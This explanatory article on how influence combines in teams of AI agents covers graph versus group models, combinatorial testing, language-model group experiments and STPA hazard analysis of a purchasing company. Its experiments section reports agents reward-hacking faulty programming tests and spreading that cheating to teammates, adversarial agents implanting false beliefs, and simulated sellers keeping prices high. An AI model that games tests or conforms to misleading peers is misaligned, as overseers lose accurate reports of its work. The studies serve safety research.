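The exact translation works only if one agent changes at a time. Copying a neighbour changes only one agent per step, so the translation can't cover a rule under which all members of a group change together, as Arenas and colleagues point out. A team of AI agents that votes and then has everyone adopt the result would follow such a rule.

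### Does a graph need groups?

Peixoto and colleagues conclude that graphs can reproduce any model that uses groups, because an agent's rule on a graph can use all its incoming messages at once. They also argue that group models are more restrictive, because in the ones they examine, all members of a group share one interaction function, while on a graph each agent can have its own rule and its own set of senders.

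This approach suits the purchasing company, where influence is often one-sided. The Auditor responds to the combination of what the Forecaster and the Buyer do, but the Forecaster does not respond that way to the Buyer and the Auditor. Two arrows into the Auditor and a rule for how it responds to them describe this more naturally than a group of three in which every agent has the same role.

Arenas and colleagues accept that graphs can do this, but they want any comparison to count the complexity of both the graph and the rule, because a simpler graph can need a more complex rule. They consider the linear case of Llabrés and colleagues a real simplification because its weights stay fixed. The new model is just as exact in the nonlinear case, but its weights change, and someone who had recorded only group meetings would find them harder to estimate than the original rule.

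A graph of pairwise links can lose information about which agents form a group, as an example from Rommens and colleagues shows. Suppose an agent acts only when all the other members of one of its groups are active. If four agents form a single group, an agent with two active neighbours out of three stays idle. If they instead form the four possible groups of three, the same agent acts. The graph is the same in both cases, with every agent linked to every other. The analyst can still use the graph, but must include the list of groups in the rules for when agents act.

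Recording a large group as links between pairs can also take more space than listing its members. A five-agent group can be listed with five names, but recording it as links takes ten links with two names each. For many separate groups of size k, Rommens and colleagues calculate that the list of links is about k − 1 times as long.

How much a model can be simplified also depends on what it has to reproduce. Arenas and colleagues cite simulations in which a model with a fixed pairwise infection rate closely matched the eventual level of a disease that spread through groups, but not the course of the outbreak. Such a model could be good enough for estimating long-run costs but useless to an operator deciding when to intervene.

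Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics*, traces much of the disagreement to whether "graph model" means a strictly pairwise rule or only a list of the neighbours that a rule may use. A strictly pairwise rule adds a separate term for each neighbour, so changing neighbour j's state has the same effect whatever neighbour k's state is. It therefore can't reproduce the product of their states, xⱼxₖ, in which changing j's state by one unit changes the result by xₖ.

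Moutuou suggests choosing the drawing to fit the question. A graph suits questions about what enters one agent's decision, because each decision has an agent at its centre. Drawing the group may be clearer when an event belongs to the group as a whole and has no single agent at its centre. For the purchasing company, this would favour arrows for the Auditor's comparison and perhaps a group for a meeting in which several agents settle on a joint plan.

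The rule also determines how much information about groups an analyst must keep. *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs* (Cozzo, 2026) examines the same class of models as Llabrés and colleagues, in which agents respond to the fraction of a group that disagrees. If the response is linear, one weight per link is enough. If it depends on the square of the fraction, the analyst also needs a weight for each pair of neighbours, based on how often they appear together in the agent's groups and how large those groups are. A cubic response also requires weights for sets of three. These sets of neighbours do not get larger as the groups do, so an analyst could describe a squared response in groups of 50 by recording at most two neighbours at a time.

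This simplification no longer holds when agents respond to a threshold, such as switching once a majority disagrees. In general, such a rule depends on combinations as large as the groups themselves. Cozzo proves that none of the required weights can be left out for the kinds of rule studied, because if two arrangements of groups differ in any of those weights, some rule of that kind will behave differently in them. An analyst who knows whether agents respond gradually or at a threshold can therefore tell whether links are enough before drawing any groups.

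### An order that no drawing can change

Rommens and colleagues also prove that changing the drawing can't change how many inputs have to act together. Suppose an agent's rule is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one of three causes. A term that leaves out the Auditor has the same value whether or not the Auditor errs. The mixed difference adds that value as often as it subtracts it, so the term cancels. Terms that leave out another cause cancel in the same way. So if the mixed difference isn't zero, at least one term must contain all three causes.

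The mixed difference depends only on outcomes, so every model that reproduces those outcomes exactly gives the same value, whether it uses arrows, groups or several layers of links. In this sense, the number of agents that act jointly is a property of the dynamics, and the choice of diagram only affects where it appears in the model.

The result does not contradict Peixoto and colleagues' main claim, because their graphs can have rules with terms for three agents. But the proof applies to a particular scale. Taking logarithms of probabilities changes the outcomes being modelled, so it can change how many causes act jointly, as it did for the noisy-OR.

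Peixoto and colleagues also argue that any useful rule with many inputs must have some simpler structure. Listing the results of an arbitrary rule with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, would take tens of thousands of petabytes of storage. Scientists can only work with rules that have a shorter description, so Peixoto and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat those rules as indivisible.

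Rommens and colleagues agree that useful rules are short, but point out that a short rule can still involve all its inputs jointly. Suppose three agents pass along the difference between target and actual stock, and each might accidentally reverse its sign. The final sign is wrong if an odd number of agents reverse it, so a shortage becomes a surplus if one or all three make the mistake, but not if two do. If a wrong sign counts as 1 and a correct sign as 0, the three-way mixed difference is 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. Because this is not zero, no sum of effects from single agents and pairs can reproduce the rule.

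For the purchasing company, an analyst can keep the arrows, but no numbers on them would let the noisy-OR predict both the seven harmless weeks and the harmful one. To write a better rule, the analyst has to know which combinations matter.

### The cost of testing combinations

A team of 20 agents has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 quadruples. If each agent always responded the same way, an analyst could test every agent, pair and triple, plus the healthy team, in 1,351 runs. Language models' responses vary from run to run, so the analyst has to estimate a probability of failure for each combination.

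Suppose the team fails about half of the time and the analyst wants to detect an effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. Measuring the effect of one agent's error takes about 400 runs, split between runs with and without the error. Measuring the joint effect of two errors takes 1,600 runs, and that of three takes 6,400. The total quadruples with each extra agent because the number of combinations of errors doubles and so does the number of runs needed for each. Many triples can share the runs in which only one or two agents err, but checking all 1,140 triples would still take about 1.1 million runs. Even if no triple had a joint effect, roughly 50 would appear to have one by chance.

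Software testers reduce the number of tests they need by covering many combinations with each test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. Testing every combination of values for every four inputs separately would take 48,450,000 tests. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers one combination for each of the 4,845 sets of four inputs. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen tests would be enough.

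This method works less well for inserted errors. A device should still work when all 20 of its inputs have ordinary values. But if the inputs are 20 agents that each either err or don't, a compact set of tests will make about half of them err in a typical run. Such a team would probably fail for some simple reason, which would hide any joint effect. The method is better suited to varying ordinary conditions, such as request length, message order or the available tools.

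### How many factors software failures need

Testing small combinations makes sense only if most failures need few factors. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on this from several kinds of software by counting the conditions required to trigger each failure. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives a two-condition example, in which the software failed when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing either setting alone might miss this failure.

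| Software | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical devices, 109 recalls | Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the faults, and the most complex needed four conditions |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache web server | More than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe | Testing all pairs found over 80% of some planning faults, but only about half of the faults in the engine and interfaces |
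| Operating system functions in 15 commercial systems | Testing single values triggered more than 80% of the errors detected |

Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data. No failure needed more than six conditions in any of the software for which they had full counts. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page by the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing combinations of four to six factors because testing only pairs misses too many failures. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work on thousands of failure reports also found no more than six interacting variables.

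In the data Kuhn and colleagues studied, failures in products already in use were easier to trigger than those in systems under development, even though testing should already have removed the simple ones. Some famous failures were also simple. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a number conversion failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field crashed the network and disabled the ship.

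The evidence is limited. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail for Kuhn and colleagues to count the conditions. Reports probably contain too few failures that need eight conditions, because such failures are less likely to happen and harder to reproduce and explain afterwards. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the data from the studies it collects "certainly not conclusive", and one of those studies used errors that researchers had planted.

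It is also uncertain how well these numbers apply to AI agents. A condition in these studies is usually the value of an input, while an agent's error can take many forms and depend on the whole conversation. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. Teams of agents that exchange messages for many rounds are software of this kind. The data suggest that it is sensible to start with single errors and pairs, but they don't justify ignoring larger combinations.

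An analyst can use safeguards to decide which larger combinations to test first. Safeguards create joint effects by design, because each one that works adds another error that must occur before harm can follow. In the purchasing company, the owner knows that the Auditor's limit and the evening check both protect against an inflated estimate. An obvious test is therefore to make both safeguards fail together with the Forecaster, and this finds the failure at once. In a team of 20 agents, an analyst would similarly list the serious harms, identify the safeguards against each, and test those safeguards together before trying the rest of the 1,140 triples.

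## Experiments on groups of language models

The joint effect in the purchasing company came from rules its owner wrote. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether language models also combine each other's messages in ways that separate links can't describe.

In ordinary spread over links, each neighbour separately tries to influence an agent, as in the noisy-OR. An agent may instead respond nonlinearly to the number or share of neighbours who agree, such as by ignoring one but following five. This is already a joint effect on the scale where the response is nonlinear, but any five neighbours would have the same effect. Results that depend on which agents meet at the same time are harder to represent with a coupling graph, because a count of contacts doesn't record that. Few researchers have designed experiments to distinguish these patterns.

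### The same contacts in different meetings

*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (Gu, Cao and Zhu, 2026) reports the most direct test, which fixed who met whom and how often, and changed only how the meetings were grouped. Each group had six members that ran on the same small language model. Each member started out for or against a motion, such as abandoning school uniforms, and had a human-written argument for its side. In each meeting, it read the arguments of everyone else present and answered whether it supported the motion. The outcome measure was the model's probability of answering "support", averaged over each member's meetings and then over the members.

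They compared three schedules:

- **Base:** 40 meetings of three. Each of the ten possible trios among members 1 to 5 meets twice, and four further trios, two of which include member 6, meet five times each.
- **Regrouped:** 40 meetings of three, but four different trios containing the same pairs replace the four further ones.
- **Resized:** 26 meetings. Six meetings of all five core members replace the 20 meetings of their trios.

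The regrouping works because different sets of trios can contain the same pairs. For example, 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 2-4-6 and 3-5-6 contain the same twelve pairs as 1-2-4, 1-3-5, 2-3-6 and 4-5-6. The resizing works because any two core members meet six times either way.

Gu and colleagues tested six open models on 14 motions, with 1,920 combinations of members and starting stances for each model and motion. Resizing changed group support by a root mean square of 4.36 percentage points, and regrouping by 2.59. Resizing had the larger effect in all six models and in 81 of the 84 model-motion pairs. It also moved support an average of 1.72 points towards the side that most of the five core members initially took, while regrouping moved it in no consistent direction.

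### Why a contact network predicts no effect from regrouping

A contact network records how often each pair met. The base and regrouped schedules have the same count for every pair, and all their meetings have three members, so any rule that uses only the network must give the same result for both.

A pairwise rule can still predict a difference if the analyst applies it to each meeting separately. Gu and colleagues measured each member's answer when alone and when paired with each of the other members. They expressed these answers as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of support and opposition. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% probability of support, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. For each meeting, their rules add up the separate effects of the members present, multiply them by a weight, and convert the total into a probability.

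Suppose member 1 has log-odds of 0 when alone, members 2 and 3 each raise it by 2, and members 4 and 5 have no effect. For simplicity, let the weight be 1.

| Member 1's two meetings | Log-odds of support | Probability of support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 2 and 3, then with 4 and 5 | 4 and 0 | 98% and 50% | 74% |
| With 2 and 4, then with 3 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 88% and 88% | 88% |

Member 1 meets the same people equally often in both rows. But when members 2 and 3 attend together, hearing both has little more effect than hearing one, because one is enough to make member 1 nearly certain. The contact network averages the log-odds before converting to a probability, so it gets an average of 2 and predicts 88% in both rows.

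This error comes from the order of the calculation. The members in the example have only separate effects on the log-odds scale, but members 2 and 3 have a joint effect on the probability scale, as independent senders do under the noisy-OR.

### What the pairwise rules leave unexplained

The table below shows the share of the mean squared change that the best rule explained for each model. "None" means no rule did better than predicting no change.

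| Model | Change from resizing (points) | Explained | Change from regrouping (points) | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 5.61 | 49% | 4.38 | 70% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 3.09 | 34% | 2.30 | 76% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 6.70 | 11% | 3.87 | 30% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 5.33 | 12% | 2.39 | 22% |
| Phi4-mini | 3.22 | None | 1.39 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.23 | None | 1.20 | None |

For Granite and LFM, regrouping therefore worked mostly through pairwise influence that depended on who shared a meeting. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best rule differed between models and the researchers could identify it only afterwards. However, they took the weights from a separate experiment on other motions rather than fitting the rules to the group results.

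Four people together had only 16–28% more influence than two, so adding up their effects badly overestimated the change in most models. One of the rules gives each person less weight in a larger meeting, which makes it pairwise only in the looser sense. It predicted an average pull of 0.65 points towards the majority, but the observed pull was 1.72.

The rest could come from joint effects or from inaccurate weights. Gu and colleagues did not compare every combination of arguments, which would have settled the question, but their separate experiment provides some direct evidence. In Granite, one opponent shifted a member's log-odds by 4.6 on average, and two shifted it by 6.9. In Gemma4-E2B, the shifts were 1.7 and 5.1. If the opponents were equally persuasive on average, additive effects would have produced shifts of 9.2 and 3.4 with two opponents. The mixed differences are then −2.3 and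 +1.7, so both models had joint effects even on the log-odds scale, in opposite directions. Adding three neutral statements also reduced a single opponent's influence on Granite by 2.2.

An analyst can calculate in advance how far the contact network and the meeting-by-meeting rule could disagree. The gap for one member is at most 0.048 times the variance of its predicted log-odds across meetings. In the first row of the example, the variance is 4, so the gap can't exceed 19 points, and it is 14. The average variance was between 7 and 14 for Granite, LFM and Gemma, but below 1 for the other three models. Gu and colleagues conclude that a contact network loses little for those three. However, a small gap only means that the two calculations agree, and for Phi4-mini and Qwen they agreed on predictions that were no better than assuming resizing had no effect.

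The experiment measures one response from a fixed starting point. Members started every meeting with their initial stance, so no member heard an argument from another that had changed its stance, and no feedback loop could form. A majority's extra 1.72 points might grow or fade over successive meetings. Resizing reduced the number of meetings from 40 to 26, and the largest model had only about four billion parameters. The analysis was exploratory and used measurements from a larger project.

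### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia let such responses accumulate. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), they gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". One agent at a time then saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. Most of the models they tested had an S-shaped response to the majority, which closely followed the formula

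log-odds of choosing "k" = 2bm

Here m is the fraction of the group that supports "k" minus the fraction that supports the other option, and b is the model's majority force. With b = 2, an agent chooses "k" 69% of the time when 60% of the group supports it, and 92% of the time when 80% does.

The response is nonlinear in probabilities, but the formula contains no joint effect on the log-odds scale. In a group of N agents, each supporter of "k" adds 2b/N to the log-odds and each opponent subtracts the same amount, regardless of who else is present. An ordinary graph with equal weights can therefore reproduce the formula. The weights must change with group size, because the majority force of most models weakened in larger groups.

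Near an even split, the majority force b is the gain of a feedback loop, so a small lead tends to grow only if b is above 1. At b = 1.2, a group would settle with about 83% of its agents on one side. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if b exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

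In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. The version published in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000.

Following the majority is harmless when agents are choosing a meaningless label, but it can also spread mistakes. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up preprints linked majority-following to incorrect answers and unsafe values.

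### The number or the share of adversaries

In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a fixed group responds to the share of agents on each side. Adversarial influence may work the same way. Gu and colleagues report that Wu, Cekinmez and colleagues (2026) found in *How does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?* that the share of adversaries in a deliberation, not their number, predicts defection. Agents would then be responding to the make-up of the whole group, whereas under the noisy-OR, extra honest agents would not weaken the adversaries' influence.

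*Believed but Not Said* (2026) suggests that the share of adversaries is not always enough to predict how often agents are misled. The experiment compared an agent paired with one adversary, who wrote half of the messages, to a group of ten in which one adversary wrote a tenth of them. Agents in the group were only slightly less likely to hold the false belief in private. Adding honest agents made some models less likely to hold it and others more likely. One possible reason is ordinary spread with a feedback loop, in which honest agents who adopt a false claim begin to repeat it and so can raise the share of misleading messages without any new adversaries.

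The separate experiment by Gu and colleagues also suggests that the number of agents matters. When they increased the other agents in an agent's group from two opponents and one ally to six opponents and three allies, several models moved further towards the opponents. The ratio of opponents to allies stayed at two to one, but because the agent itself counts as an ally, the opponents' share of the whole group rose from 50% to 60%.

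*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) forecasts how a population of 12 agents will behave from the share of unwanted responses, called dismissals, that an agent sees. Honest agents sometimes dismiss, and adversaries always do. If two of the 12 are adversaries and the honest ones dismiss 10% of the time, an agent will see a dismissal in about (10 × 0.1 + 2)/12 = 25% of its observations. The paper combines this share with one agent's response to different numbers of dismissals among its last five observations, and looks for a dismissal rate that would lead honest agents to keep dismissing at the same rate. This method allows for a nonlinear response and for feedback, but it treats all agents as interchangeable and ignores what they write and whether they keep meeting the same partners.

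Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases, and that these effects changed nonlinearly with group size. Measurements from a team of five therefore may not hold for a team of 50. The strength of a link can vary even when the team stays the same. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted a standard model of opinion change to discussions between language models and found that the agents' influence on each other depended on the input. Their model is built from separate links, so the finding is a reason to let link strengths vary with the task, not to add joint effects.

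### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that just returned the wrong answer the test required.

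Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each round, an agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, with nothing to show whether it had been accepted. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

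These two percentages group agents with one cheating neighbour together with agents that have six, so they don't show whether the effect grows in proportion to the number of cheating neighbours or has a threshold. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared record. The last column below shows what the noisy-OR would predict for three cheats if each were as strong as the first.

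| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats under the noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The first cheat by a teammate has most of the effect, so the response is neither proportional to the number of cheats nor delayed until several teammates have cheated. For GPT-4.1 and Terra, later cheats add less than the noisy-OR predicts. This might be a negative joint effect, in which the cheats partly replace each other, or it might arise because agents rarely cheat on some problems however many examples they see. The response could have a different shape in the networks, where the cheats were not marked as accepted.

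A comparison of network layouts gives weak evidence against a threshold. Vaid arranged some networks in clusters, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and linked others at random. If agents needed to see several neighbours cheat before cheating themselves, clusters should help cheating spread, because agents close to a cheater would soon see more than one. Cheating was instead more common in the random networks (34% of agents) than in the clustered ones (26%), but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

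The evidence therefore fits ordinary spread over links, with some complications. In the network experiment, cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems, and none of the 3,055 agents working on the other cheated. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a further test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

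Much of the cheating in another experiment had a common cause. In teams with a shared record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that told agents the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. An analyst who saw only the high rate of cheating in a team might wrongly attribute it to the links between the agents.

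Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, an effect the noisy-OR can't represent. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The first warning lowered the log-odds of cheating by 2.9, and the second lowered them by a further 1.9. With so few cheaters left, the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, so the warnings may have had separate, equal effects on the log-odds.

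There is better evidence that the effect of a warning depends on whether the system has accepted the cheat. A warning multiplied the odds of cheating by about 0.04, but the reduction was smaller once the system had accepted the cheat, with a multiplier of 0.14. If this difference is real, no fixed strength for the link from the honest agent will be correct in both situations. Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work.

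### Coordination without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for joint effects in the behaviour of agents that never exchanged messages. In each round of a guessing game, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know each other's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the sum would swing back and forth around the target. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with plain instructions, 200 that also gave each agent a persona, and 200 that gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do.

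The main measure was synergy, the information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. Exclusive-or, the pattern in the Auditor's comparison of order and estimate, is a pure case. If its two inputs are random, neither alone helps predict the result, but together they determine it. Riedl classified each guess as high or low and estimated how much synergistic information each pair's current guesses gave about that pair's next guesses. A group's score was the median over its 45 pairs.

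The scores were above chance under all three instructions. A second test, which compared how well the group's total error and the individual guesses predicted the next error, also found synergy overall. But only about 3.5% of individual groups tested positive at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from combining many groups and can't identify which ones had synergy.

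The measure based on pairs would miss any information that only three or more agents provide together. Riedl therefore tested whether three agents predicted the group's next error better than the best two of them. When the agents had personas, the third agent added almost nothing, whether or not they were told to think about the others. With plain instructions, it added a little, which Riedl attributes to passing fluctuations. The agents told to think about the others were more predictable as a group, and Riedl concludes that this came from pairwise alignment. The three kinds of group solved the task about equally often.

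Synergy describes how well some observations predict others, so it doesn't prove that agents influence each other jointly. The game also contains a joint effect, because whether the sum is too high depends on all ten guesses together. Riedl found more synergy than in baselines without coordination, but the agents could affect each other only through the shared feedback. A graph of messages would therefore have no links, though an analyst could represent the game by adding a point for the sum, with arrows to and from every agent.

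### Majorities, authority and unclear roles

Huang and colleagues ran controlled tests of 15 risks in groups of agents. In one, simulated sellers kept prices high without an explicit way to coordinate. The researchers repeated each test and changed only features of the interaction, such as which agents could communicate with each other or whether one agent appeared to have authority.

In one test, agents discussed a decision over several rounds and a moderator settled it. The majority often prevailed over better-informed agents, even when the moderator initially disagreed with it. This could be a nonlinear response to the majority. It could also be ordinary spread, since a larger faction sends more messages in every round and has more chances to persuade the moderator. Telling the two apart would require varying the size of the majority while keeping the number of its messages the same.

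In another test, agents abandoned a plan that met the required standards once an agent with apparent authority preferred something else. An analyst can represent this in a pairwise model by strengthening the links from that agent, without adding a joint effect. The same may be true of a test in which agents competed for cheap computing time. Two agents sometimes gave each other priority and delayed the rest, but each of the two could have contributed separately to the delay.

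The agents also had trouble when their instructions only partly defined their roles. They did well when the roles were very clear, because they followed them, and when the roles were very unclear, because they worked out their own. When the roles were partly defined, the agents' attempts to adapt conflicted with the roles they had. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of any procedure for pausing the work, asking for clarification or changing the plan.

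## STPA: hazards as failures of control

A team of agents with no procedure for pausing or asking questions can fail even if every agent follows its instructions and every message is accurate. A coupling graph has no obvious way to represent this problem, but safety engineers would treat it as a failure of control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) on this idea. STPA is a procedure for finding hazards with that model, ideally during the system's design.

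In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast STPA with older methods, in which engineers study the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Those methods work only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and the interactions "can be examined pairwise and combined into a composite value". An analyst who checks the links of a coupling graph one at a time relies on the same conditions.

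### Accidents without a broken part

In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within constraints such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations, enforce these constraints. Accidents happen when their control is inadequate, whether or not anything has broken.

The Mars Polar Lander is one of the handbook's examples. Its computer had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. But the legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, and their sensors briefly signalled a landing, so the computer shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface and the lander crashed. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, points out that the vibration was within the design limits and that both the sensors and the computer met their specifications. The software lacked a rule against shutting down the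 engines without a current landing signal. The safety assessment overlooked this because it relied on methods that look for component failures.

Sometimes the parts belong to different organisations. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that installed an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move in this way, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing. Neither the device nor the ferries had malfunctioned, but nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

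STAMP describes control as a loop in which a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, which is its picture of the process, and a control algorithm for choosing commands. The lander's computer had a wrong process model and treated the spacecraft as if it were on the ground. For an agent that runs on a language model, the process model is whatever the agent takes to be true from its training, instructions and messages.

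Analysts draw these loops as a control structure, with each controller above whatever it controls, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Every arrow joins two boxes, so the drawing is as pairwise as a coupling graph. However, analysts label each arrow with the content of a command or report instead of a coupling strength, and they examine each arrow as part of a loop.

### The steps in the purchasing company

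An analysis of the purchasing company would begin with the losses its owner wants to avoid. Suppose these are money wasted on goods that nobody buys and customers who leave because goods have run out. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough:

- H-1: The company has more than eight weeks of sales in stock.
- H-2: The company has too little stock to fill its customers' orders.

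Neither hazard mentions an agent. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming parts or causes this early, because it makes other causes easier to overlook. In the ordering spiral with a 10% reserve, the company would reach H-1 in week 17.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The owner, who does not appear in the coupling graph, is at the top.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information it receives |
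|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Auditor and Buyer | Rules for refusals, size of the reserve | No regular reports |
| Auditor | Buyer | Approval or refusal | The proposed order and the Forecaster's estimate |
| Buyer | Stock, through the supplier | Orders | The Forecaster's estimate |

The Recorder and the Forecaster provide the feedback, but no controller learns how much stock the company has or how much its customers buy. The coupling graph contained only agents, so it did not show this gap.

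The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst considers four types for each command. The fourth type, wrong duration, applies only to commands that last for some time. Suppose a refusal blocks all orders for a product until the Auditor lifts it, and the supplier accepts orders only until Friday.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
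|---|---|---|
| Not given | The Auditor does not refuse an order when stock already exceeds eight weeks of sales | H-1 |
| Given | The Auditor refuses a normal order when stock is about to run out | H-2 |
| Given at the wrong time | Stock is low, and the Auditor refuses an oversized order too late for the Buyer to submit a smaller one by Friday | H-2 |
| Given for the wrong duration | The Auditor keeps a refusal in force after the company has sold its excess stock and is running low | H-2 |

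The context has to describe the actual state of the warehouse, not what the Auditor believes about it. A wrong belief is a possible cause of the unsafe command, so it belongs in the next step.

The analyst then turns each entry into a requirement. The first row becomes "The Auditor must refuse orders when stock exceeds eight weeks of sales." The Auditor can't meet this requirement because it has no stock or sales data. It could apply its existing rule perfectly every week and still not prevent H-1.

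Leveson and Thomas say that the four types cover every way a command can be unsafe. An analyst can still miss some cases, because they have to think of the contexts in which each command would be dangerous.

### How the Auditor comes to approve too much

In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

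By week 18 of the spiral, the warehouse holds almost 8,900 units, and customers still buy 1,000 a week. The log shows last week's order of 2,113 units. The Forecaster therefore estimates demand at 2,008, and the Buyer adds its 10% reserve and proposes ordering 2,208. The Auditor finds that the order fits the estimate and approves it. In the Auditor's process model, customers want about 2,000 units a week. That belief comes from a log of orders that the Auditor itself approved, so each approval makes the next one look more reasonable.

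The log is accurate but misleading as a record of demand. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aviation, in which a sensor correctly reports that an aircraft's wheels are not turning, although the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving.

Thomas has since proposed a more formal way to write scenarios. It separates cases where the controller received bad feedback from cases where it received adequate feedback and still gave the wrong command. The two kinds of case need different repairs. In the spiral, the Auditor needs sales and stock figures. If it had already received them but ignored them because its instructions mentioned only the estimate, the company would have to change the instructions instead.

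Delay can produce another scenario. Suppose the owner adds a stock report, but it is two weeks old when it reaches the Auditor. After the company sells its excess stock, the report still shows a full warehouse, so the Auditor keeps its refusal in force until the shelves are empty.

Two controllers may also work against each other even when each acts sensibly on the information it has. For example, the owner tells the Buyer to stock up for a holiday but forgets to tell the Auditor. The Buyer proposes a large order, the Auditor refuses it, and the company runs out of goods in its busiest week.

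Finally, the Auditor may correctly refuse an order and the Buyer may place it anyway. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow for a command does not mean the receiver will obey, so the analyst has to consider what happens if the command gets lost, arrives late or has no effect.

A table of link strengths could contain the same six numbers in all of these scenarios. An analyst could extend the diagram with delays on the arrows, points for the owner, stock and sales, and a rule for the Auditor that depends on what it believes, but would first have to know that these details matter. The steps of STPA are a systematic way to identify such details.

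### Several controllers at once

Some failures require several errors in the same week. In the earlier example with added safeguards, an oversized order reached the warehouse only if the Forecaster, the Auditor and the Recorder all went wrong. An analyst using STPA can list each of these errors without finding the combination. Leveson and Thomas say that nobody should omit an unsafe command just because a safeguard would probably catch it. "The Auditor does not refuse an order above 2,000 units" therefore goes on the list even though a program cancels such orders every evening. The analyst avoids searching through many combinations, but the list does not distinguish an error that needs two others to cause harm from one that causes harm by itself.

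The approach works less well when a command's safety depends on what another controller is doing. Suppose the company replaces its Buyer with two Buyers. When stock is low, either can order the 1,000 units the company needs.

| Buyer A | Buyer B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Does not order | Enough stock |
| Does not order | Orders | Enough stock |
| Orders | Orders | 1,000 units too many |
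| Does not order | Does not order | Shortage |

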